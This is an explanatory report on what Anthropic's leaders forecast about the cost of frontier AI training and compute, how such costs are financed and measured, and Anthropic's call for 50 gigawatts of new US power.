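# What Anthropic's leaders have said about the cost of frontier AI computing and the risk of overinvestment

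## How AI computing is paid for and what "training cost" can mean

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president, founded it in 2021 with five colleagues. Its main rival is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei was vice president of research there and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he left at the end of 2020. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's finances comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public.

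Since 2024 Amodei has spoken publicly about what AI computing costs and who can afford it. He forecast training runs of $10 billion and then $100 billion, Anthropic asked the US government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power, and in December 2025 he warned that some AI companies were taking on larger financial commitments than was safe. These statements use ambiguous terms. For example, "the cost of training a model" can differ twentyfold or more depending on what the speaker counts.

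### Why developers buy more computing each year

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to build and run AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips, electrical power or money, and they switch freely between these.

Developers want more computing power because models have improved predictably when trained with more of it. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that giving fairly simple algorithms more computation and data produces systems that are better at cognitive tasks across the board. He and his colleagues first measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws, and developers have bet heavily on them. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI historically used about 100 times as much training compute for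 each whole-numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, with GPT-5 as an exception.

Better algorithms also cut the cost of a given level of ability, by a factor of about four a year on Amodei's estimate. He told the CFR audience that spending had still risen about tenfold a year, because a cheaper unit of intelligence makes the next, smarter model a better buy. If both round numbers are right, a developer gets the equivalent of 40 times the previous year's computing, because it spends ten times as much and each dollar buys four times as much.

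### The final run and the research behind it

A training run is the computation that produces one model. It can last for months and uses a cluster, a large group of chips connected closely enough to work on a single job. When the run ends, the company uses the cluster for something else. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, and it costs money every time somebody asks a question.

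Outsiders tend to forget how much computing a company does before the final training run, which produces the named model. The company tries ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. R&D compute covers all of this plus the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Denain and Wu already had an estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Because those two publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate what their final runs had cost. Final runs took less than half of the total at all three companies. The sample is small and does not include Anthropic, but the pattern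 held across companies of very different sizes.

The breakdown for Anthropic is rougher. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or $6.8 billion in total. According to the prospectus, compute and infrastructure came to 160 percent of revenue that year, as reported by Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. On revenue of $4.6 billion, that is about $7.4 billion, fairly close to Epoch AI's total.

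The reported cost of a model depends heavily on which category of spending is counted, as the case of DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek is the Chinese company whose cheap model alarmed Washington in early 2025. At the CFR event, Amodei accepted that it had spent a few million dollars on the model, but added that it had also spent billions on the research and effort around it, much as American companies had. The two figures for the same model differ roughly a thousandfold.

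### A $10 billion cluster

People also quote the purchase price of the cluster that trained a model as the model's cost. An invented example shows how this price relates to the other figures.

Suppose a company pays $10 billion for a cluster and expects it to last five years, or 60 months. It then uses the whole cluster for three months to train one model. Three months is a twentieth of the cluster's life, so the run uses up a twentieth of its price:

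$10 billion × (3 ÷ 60) = $0.5 billion

Electricity and staff cost extra. Suppose that the experiments, failed runs and data generation behind the model took four times as much computing as the final run (the ratio is made up, but it fits what Denain and Wu found). Together with the final run, they take up 15 months of the cluster's life and cost $2.5 billion. The model's cost can then be truthfully reported as $0.5 billion for the final run, $2.5 billion for all the R&D computing, or $10 billion for the whole cluster.

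The training cost also depends on how long the cluster is assumed to stay in use. If newer chips make the cluster not worth running after three years, the same three-month run costs about $0.83 billion.

Which figure to use depends on the question. A calculation of whether a particular model made a profit should exclude the 45 months in which the cluster did other work. The full $10 billion matters when asking who can afford to compete at all, because somebody has to put up that amount before the run can start.

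Amodei used what he called a "cartoonish cartoon example" to show how the timing of these costs affects a company's accounts. He gave it in a mid-2025 interview on Cheeky Pint, hosted by John Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe, and left out the cost of inference to keep the sums simple. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That same year the company spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on the one after that. The accounts show losses of $100 million, then $800 million, then $8 billion, even though each model that has reached the market has earned twice what it cost to train. The newest model, by far the most expensive, has not earned anything yet.

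### Renting, leasing and building

AI developers own little of the computing hardware they use. The simplest arrangement is to rent from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which owns the buildings and chips and charges for access. Epoch AI found that OpenAI rented practically all of its compute in 2024. The drawback for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), is that the cloud companies sell competing AI products and may put their own needs first. They are also Anthropic's investors and customers.

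A developer can instead lease the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up solely for the deal. That company buys more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover much of any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest. The other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom doesn't back, pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

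When an AI company announces its own data centers, other firms will usually build them to meet its needs. In the same case study, developers at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build space for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Fluidstack, a data center operator, rents the space from them, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and Google has agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults. In each of these deals, the lenders provide the money at the start because someone else has promised to make payments for years.

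### Ordering ahead, and what the buyer then owes

Computing capacity takes time to build, and one to two years is a reasonable estimate for the whole delay. A site needs a large grid connection, permits and electrical equipment before it can operate, and the chips for the Apollo-led deal arrive in about 16 batches over a little more than a year. Global Data Center Hub, citing the prospectus, reported that Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. The company's public announcements are consistent with this. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for capacity that it expected to start using in 2027. Buildings can take longer than chips, so a developer may commit to the building first and choose the chips later.

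A developer therefore has to estimate today how much computing its customers will want the year after next. It has to pay for what it orders, even if that turns out to be too much. If it orders too little, it can try to buy more at short notice, but that is expensive. Anthropic disclosed that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

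A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity over coming years. Many are "take-or-pay", so the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Chip leases tend to run for about five years, but some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts run for 20, long enough to outlast several generations of chips. By contrast, many of the developer's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

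A headline total can overstate what a company is bound to pay. SpaceX, which rents out part of its data center capacity, said in a share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Three years at that price would cost about $45 billion, while 90 days would cost less than $4 billion. Other contracts lapse if the supplier cannot find financing or a building. Payments can also be spread over many years. Of the $900.9 billion of obligations in Anthropic's November 2026 filing, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

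### Gigawatts

People in the industry usually measure a data center's size in units of power. A gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a megawatt is one million watts. Power is a useful measure because it is often the scarcest resource on the site and it stays meaningful when a building holds several kinds of chip.

A power figure is easy to convert into a number of chips. One SpaceX site offers Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). When Anthropic announced that it was expanding its use of Google's chips, it gave the scale as up to one million TPUs, well over a gigawatt of power, and tens of billions of dollars.

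A gigawatt of computing capacity has both a purchase price and a yearly rent. The deals that Epoch AI traced imply a purchase price of roughly $45 billion, about $34 billion for the chips and $11 billion for the buildings. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh that renting compute costs around $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, or $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. He didn't specify a period, but only a year fits the other numbers, because spreading the price of the chips over five years and the buildings over ten gives about $8 billion a year before interest, electricity and profit.

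Patel estimated that OpenAI began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with somewhat less, and he expected both to end the year above 5. But gigawatts are a poor guide to how much computing gets done, because by his account the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

### Annualized revenue and revenue earned

Companies like to compare these costs with their annualized revenue, also known as run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Anthropic's formula as 28 days of usage fees times 13, plus a month of subscriptions times 12. The result would match the past year's revenue for a company with steady sales, but it is far higher for one growing as fast as Anthropic.

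At the end of 2025 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion, a figure that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took from the prospectus. The gap had widened by July 2026, when the company reported an annualized figure above $65 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, while its revenue for the 12 months to the end of June works out at about $20 billion. The July figure was a fair description of the pace at the time, since third-quarter revenue came to just under $17 billion, or just under $68 billion a year. But Anthropic had to pay its suppliers' bills for the first half of 2026 from the $16.3 billion it earned in those six months, or from investors' money.

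## The forecasts of $10 billion and $100 billion training runs

Amodei made most of his cost forecasts in interviews, usually when asked how long developers could keep scaling up. He gave an early one to the venture capital firm a16z in 2023. He returned to the subject in April 2024, in The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024), and again that June, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024). The June interviewer was Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and hosts its podcast, *In Good Company*. The best-known version, from November 2024, is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. The forecasts' amounts, dates and wording changed from one interview to the next.

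| Interview | Cost at the time | Forecast | What he was pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z, 2023 | About $100 million | About $1 billion in 2024; several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | A model |
| The Ezra Klein Show, April 2024 | About $100 million | About $1 billion for models already in training; $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | A model |
| Norges Bank Investment Management, June 2024 | About $100 million | About $1 billion for models already in training; $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027 | A model |
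| Lex Fridman Podcast, November 2024 | About $1 billion | A few billion in 2025; perhaps above $10 billion in 2026; $100 billion by 2027 | Unclear up to 2026, then a cluster |

In 2023 Dario Amodei thought the cost of training a model might reach $10 billion in 2025, but by November 2024 he was saying 2026. He gave the $1 billion figure he mentioned to Fridman a margin of "plus or minus a factor of three", or about $330 million to $3 billion.

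### A model, a company or a cluster

Until mid-2024, Amodei was clearly talking about the cost of models. He told Klein that current models cost "of order $100 million to train", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*.

It is less clear what Amodei's figures measure in the Fridman interview. Fridman asked about the expense of building bigger and bigger data centers. Amodei answered that most of the leading companies were "operating in roughly 1 billion scale", which sounds like a company's spending, but then said that those were the models "that exist now or are being trained now". He gave amounts for 2025 and 2026 without saying what they would pay for. He specified that only for 2027, when the $100 billion would pay for a cluster.

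Amodei's words could refer to the price of a data center or the cost of training a single model, and reporters interpreted them differently. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported the forecast as one about data center prices. The Marketing AI Institute told its readers that training a single model might cost more than $10 billion in 2026.

Even the 2027 sentence is ambiguous, because the transcript has no main verb: "probably by 2027, their ambitions to build hundred billion dollar clusters". He may have meant that by 2027 companies would want to build such clusters, or he may have said "there are ambitions" and meant that companies already wanted to have them by 2027. He then said he thought all of it would happen, so he expected the clusters to be built.

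Forecasting a $100 billion cluster is also a much smaller claim than forecasting a $100 billion training run. If the cluster lasts five years, a three-month run would account for only about $5 billion of its price. The switch from training runs to clusters probably explains why the Fridman figures rise roughly threefold a year up to 2026 and then tenfold in one step.

He told Tangen that if algorithms and chips also kept improving at their current pace, there was a good chance that models at those prices would be better than most humans at most things. He told Fridman that $100 billion might not be enough, in which case developers would need still more scale or a more efficient way of using it. He also said that the trend could stop altogether for reasons such as a shortage of good training data, though he would bet against that one.

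### Why cheaper training did not mean less spending

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models and had apparently cost far less. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent. If developers could train a leading model for a few million dollars, forecasts of $10 billion training runs looked far too high. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that falling costs normally lead developers to spend more on training.

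His reasoning starts from a hypothetical scale on which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. If a new method then makes training twice as efficient, the 40 percent model costs only $5 million. A developer with a $10 million budget could save the other $5 million, or spend the full budget on a model that would previously have cost $20 million and that solves about 46 percent of the tasks.

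Amodei claims that developers always choose a better model over saving money, because greater intelligence is worth so much more. He says they then raise the budget as well, "limited only by the company's financial resources". He estimated a fourfold efficiency gain each year, well above the 1.68-fold gain in a paper his team had published in 2020.

The argument assumes that buyers will keep valuing the next step up in capability, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee. If most customers decided that a model solving 60 percent of their tasks was good enough, developers would have a reason to keep the savings, or competitors would force them to lower prices. Amodei's evidence was that customers hadn't yet settled for good enough.

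The essay also gives a rare cost figure for one of Anthropic's own models. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train", and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to make it. That figure made DeepSeek's low cost look much less extraordinary. Amodei expected costs to fall about fourfold in a year, and he judged DeepSeek's base model to be about a factor of two behind the American ones, so a cost eight times lower would be on trend. Eight times DeepSeek's stated cost of $6 million is $48 million, which is roughly consistent with "a few $10M's".

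The Sonnet figure fits poorly with his own forecasts, though. By his dates, Anthropic trained the model in roughly the first four months of 2024, about when he told Klein that models costing around $1 billion were already in training. He may well have meant larger models or those of other companies, and Sonnet was only mid-sized. But in January 2025 he still considered Sonnet notably ahead of DeepSeek's model on many tests, so a developer could evidently compete at the frontier for a small fraction of $1 billion.

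He didn't lower his forecasts after DeepSeek. In the essay, he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Soon afterwards he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had long ago expected the trend to hold up to models costing $10 billion to train, "which now we're getting to".

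### What a final run cost in 2026

The best evidence on final training runs comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders. On December 4, 2026, he disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had typically guessed too high. The count includes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage that follows a model's initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

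Turning operations into dollars takes two assumptions. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40 percent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, and that it rents for $2 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 = about $140 million

Both rates are rough. If chips did half as much useful work, or rented for twice as much, the estimate would double to $280 million, while newer chips could bring it below $140 million. At the original rates, a $10 billion run would need about 7 × 10^27 operations, some 70 times Kaplan's ceiling.

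In 2023, Amodei put the typical cost of training a model at about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. Most of the Claude models of 2026 probably cost no more than that to train. His figures of $1 billion for 2024 and $10 billion for 2025 or 2026 were much too high as forecasts of the cost of Anthropic's final training runs.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which are probably the biggest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, thought Kaplan's statement was consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable model lines. He used a figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5.0, which comes to about $420 million at the same assumed rates.

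On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nesov expects that run in January 2027 and guesses that it will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or about $2.1 billion. He is an outsider, and he had just halved another of his guesses, the computing used to train the Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000 after Kaplan's disclosure. Still, the 2027 run would cost $10 billion only if his guess for it were too low by a factor of about five.

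Kaplan's figures cover Anthropic alone, and a competitor may have trained something much more expensive.

The final run stayed cheap while the models improved so much because, according to Kaplan, better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold gain each year, the gain from 2023 to 2026 would be 64-fold, so a $140 million run in 2026 would match one that cost about $9 billion with the methods of 2023. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the rate held steady for three years, but it suggests that developers got something like the $10 billion model Amodei had in mind and paid far less for it. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, 凤凰网 reported.

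Most of Anthropic's final training runs never reached a huge cost, which fits poorly with Amodei's claim in the DeepSeek essay that developers put their efficiency gains back into "making even smarter models for the same huge cost".

### Research computing passed $10 billion

Spending still rose, and most of it evidently went to things other than the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. Kahn reported from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Ten final runs at the upper limit Kaplan gave would account for about $1.4 billion of that, or about a seventh.

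EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) took a lower number from the same filing for the same six months. If $8.945 billion was the total for all purposes, research cannot have cost $9.7 billion. Subtracting all of Kahn's $2.4 billion figure for serving customers from the lower total leaves about $6.5 billion for research.

The forecast holds on either reading. On the lower one, Anthropic needed to spend another $3.5 billion on research computing to pass $10 billion for the year. Josh You (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter alone. Unless research suddenly fell to about a third of that total, Anthropic's research computing spending for the year had passed $10 billion by the end of September.

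The earlier years fit the Fridman forecast about as well. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025 at $4.1 billion, and Amodei had said "a few billion". There is less evidence for 2024. Josh You estimates that the company's total compute spending was $433 million in 2023 and has grown about fourfold a year since, which implies about $1.7 billion in 2024. That total includes inference, but it is well within a factor of three of $1 billion.

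OpenAI was spending more. It committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If only a quarter of that went to research, OpenAI's spending on research compute would also exceed $10 billion.

The November 2024 forecast is therefore most accurate when read as a forecast of a year's R&D compute, which also fits what Amodei said about companies "operating" at a certain scale. This reading fits less well with what he told Klein and Tangen, because Anthropic produces several models in a year of research. In 2026 it released several, including Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Someone who heard "a $10 billion model" in 2024 would have expected a single one of these models to cost that much.

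Growth was also slower than the tenfold steps in some of his forecasts. Tenfold growth each year would have taken Anthropic's spending from $433 million in 2023 to $433 billion three years later. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That is about 90 times the 2023 figure, even though algorithms were making any given level of ability much cheaper over that period. The DeepSeek essay was therefore right, for the company as a whole, that efficiency would not bring spending down.

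### Clusters in 2026, and the $100 billion still to come

The largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2's computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. Anthropic's recent deals imply a cost of about $45 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $43 billion.

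That estimate could be far off. The price per gigawatt comes from deals for Google's chips, while Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's. A site's owner can also split it between several jobs or rent part of it out, so a site is not quite the same as a cluster. But the site would cost less than $10 billion only if the true cost were under a quarter of the estimate. If Amodei's figure for 2026 was the price of a cluster, the industry went well past it.

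The essay's forecast of millions of chips was also close, at least for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The company's chips were spread over many sites, and much of their time went to answering users.

No one has spent $100 billion on a single training run, and no known site is worth that much. But developers do have the ambition that Amodei described. Epoch AI found that by August 2026 the largest developers were planning infrastructure that would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, though such plans usually cover several sites and several years of building. The industry as a whole could afford spending on that scale, since its capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

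Amodei's $100 billion forecast extends to 2027, so it is still unresolved. At $45 billion per gigawatt, a $100 billion cluster would need about 2.2 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2, and would have to be running within the next 13 months.

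## The request for 50 gigawatts of new power

On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI Action Plan. The company suggested an "ambitious national target" of building 50 additional gigawatts of power dedicated to the AI industry by 2027, more than 20 times the power that a $100 billion cluster would need.

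Most of the accompanying requests were about permission to build. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to review permits faster and meet deadlines, approve transmission lines sooner, and consider letting developers put power plants and data centers side by side on federal land. It also suggested directing existing federal funds toward energy projects but didn't ask for new money.

Fifty gigawatts is about 4 percent of the roughly 1,250 gigawatts that American power plants can generate. The request was harder to meet than that share suggests, because the whole country added only about 40 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to figures Anthropic published later. Data centers also run day and night. Epoch AI finds that they typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, so 50 gigawatts of them would use 30 to 40 gigawatts on average. For comparison, all of US industry averaged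 120 gigawatts in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

### Why the hurry

Anthropic expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on a task by themselves for days or weeks. It projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take clusters drawing about 5 gigawatts, and that several developers would each want that much power.

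It also warned that without enough power at home, American developers might have to move abroad or postpone research. Some authoritarian governments were already courting them with cheap energy. A company that trained or stored its models in such a country would risk theft, or interference by the host government.

There is little sign of such a move so far. The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. Anthropic later pointed out that China had added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, but the extra electricity doesn't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

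### From one training run to 50 gigawatts

Anthropic made its case in more detail four months later in *Build AI in America* (2025). The company expected to use a 2-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. It assumed that "a handful" of American competitors would need similar capacity and estimated that training would need 20 to 25 gigawatts in total, which implies four or five companies. It added that many experts expected inference to use about as much power as training, or more.

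5 gigawatts × 4 or 5 companies = 20 to 25 gigawatts for training

20 to 25 gigawatts + the same again for inference = 40 to 50 gigawatts

Anthropic concluded that the US would need "at least 50 gigawatts" by 2028. Its calculation reaches that total only if there are five companies or if inference uses more than half of the power. But Anthropic also based the figure on outside forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected AI computing equipment in the US to need 56 gigawatts in 2028, not counting cooling. The RAND Corporation projected 117 gigawatts worldwide, and the US accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 74 to 132 gigawatts for all American data centers, most of it for AI.

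Anthropic's March and July figures are different claims, though people often treat them as the same because both are 50 gigawatts. In March it proposed a target for new power, on top of what AI already used. In July it forecast the total power AI would need, including existing capacity, by a date one year later than the March target. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, from February 2026, did not name a year.

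| Anthropic's statement | What the 50 gigawatts are | By when | Power for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission, March 2025 | New power to build for AI | 2027 | About 5 gigawatts by 2027 |
| *Build AI in America*, July 2025 | Minimum total capacity for US AI | 2028 | 2 gigawatts in 2027, 5 in 2028 |
| Electricity pledge, February 2026 | Minimum total capacity for US AI | "Over the next several years" | "Gigawatts", soon |

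In March, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027. The July figures imply a much smaller need. At 2 gigawatts per training run, four or five companies would need 8 to 10 gigawatts for training that year, or 16 to 20 if inference used as much as training.

Even 2 gigawatts looks high for a final training run. A run of 69 million chip-hours, the estimated ceiling for most Claude models of 2026, would use about 32,000 chips for three months and, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, draw roughly 45 megawatts. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big run will be 15 times larger, which would take about 0.7 gigawatts. If the country needs 50 gigawatts, experiments and inference will probably account for most of it.

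### The price of 50 gigawatts

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that each gigawatt costs "on the order of $10-15 billion a year". That matches the rental price Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave.

50 gigawatts × $10 billion to $15 billion = $500 billion to $750 billion a year

This yearly cost equals 1.6 to 2.3 percent of US output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. Epoch AI found that US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had reached 1.4 percent of output in the first quarter of 2026. Investment and yearly cost are different measures, but the US was evidently already spending on AI at a broadly similar scale.

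The purchase price would be much larger, about $1.9 trillion for 50 gigawatts of computing equipment and the buildings around it. That estimate scales up a figure from Epoch AI. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the cost of that site at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts, somewhat less than the $43 billion that Anthropic's own deals would imply. Private companies and their lenders would pay nearly all of the $1.9 trillion, since Anthropic mainly wanted the government to remove obstacles.

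### What the government did

The administration responded in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*, which said that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid. The plan proposed new exclusions from environmental review for data centers, and federal land for data centers and their power plants, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Anthropic had recommended both measures. The plan contained no target in gigawatts.

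It also favored "dispatchable" sources, meaning plants such as gas turbines that can run on demand. Anthropic had wanted developers to be free to choose among energy sources, and thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical over the next few years.

Anthropic praised the promise of faster permits and repeated its warning about relocation. Its complaints were about chip exports to China and the lack of stronger transparency rules for AI developers.

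Anthropic estimated that a gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so one meant to open in 2028 needed its permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years. Some developers have avoided that delay by generating their own power. Ostrovsky reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. He also notes that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

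### How much capacity exists

If the US has between half and two-thirds of the world's AI capacity, it has about 20 to 30 gigawatts. Epoch AI calculated that running every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, which would bring the world total to 40 to 45. The US estimate is at least plausible, because the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, have a combined 20.4 gigawatts.

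The research company Cleanview gives a much lower figure of 13.2 gigawatts for operating data centers in the US (Sergent 2026, *Mapped*). That count must leave out a lot of capacity, because American data centers of all kinds used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in a year, according to Canary Media, which is an average of about 36 gigawatts.

The July forecast of 50 gigawatts in total by 2028 looks achievable. Amodei expected the industry to add another 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027. On the same assumptions, that would give the US about 35 to 57 gigawatts by the end of that year, and further building in 2028 would probably take the total past 50 even at the low end of that range.

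The March target looks out of reach. Ostrovsky says that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year, so the world had perhaps 15 gigawatts for AI at the start of 2025 and the US had 7 to 10. Another 50 would bring the US total to nearly 60, slightly more than the most optimistic figure for the end of 2027. This comparison is generous because it counts data centers that draw on existing power plants, while Anthropic had asked for new power.

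Single sites are further behind. Colossus 2 led for a time with 946 megawatts of IT power, the capacity available to its computing equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it at 1,037 megawatts by November 6, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Later that month Epoch AI put Colossus 2 back in front with 1,246 megawatts. The ranking could easily be wrong, because about one in five of these estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4.

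Epoch AI projects 1,531 megawatts for Colossus 2 in early 2027. With cooling and other overhead, the site might draw about 2.1 gigawatts. That would just match Anthropic's forecast for that year, but three companies share the site. No site under construction is on track to be the 5-gigawatt data center forecast for 2028. The largest, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts of IT power when it is finished that year, and a site twice as big would need to be under construction by now. A developer could still link several sites for one training run, which the March wording, "networked computing clusters", allows.

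### Who should believe the forecast, and who pays

Anthropic buys a great deal of power, so it benefits if the country builds too much and electricity is cheap. It responded to this concern by citing outside forecasters and admitting that experts disagree about the numbers. Forecasters with no data centers to power have since raised their estimates. The research firm BloombergNEF increased its forecast of American data center demand in 2035 from 106 to 194 gigawatts in seven months, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026). A revision that large is as much evidence that these forecasts are uncertain as that demand will be high. Low forecasts have also been wrong. In 2023 one leading forecaster expected AI to need 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide by 2028, but the chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed more.

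Anthropic's proposals would also leave taxpayers with part of the loss if forecasts of AI's power demand proved too high. The company noted that makers of transformers and circuit breakers hesitate to expand in case that demand weakens. It suggested that the government guarantee their loans and promise to buy equipment when prices fall.

Households worry more about their bills. Electricity prices rose 7.1 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Customers in seven states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades that serve data centers. Boak (2026) reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that the consulting firm ICF expects growing demand to raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030.

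It is hard to establish how much of this AI has caused. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study in which states with growing demand tended to have lower prices, because more customers shared the cost of the grid. But he also cites an independent monitor, which found that data centers caused up to a quarter of the 76 percent jump in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest in early 2026.

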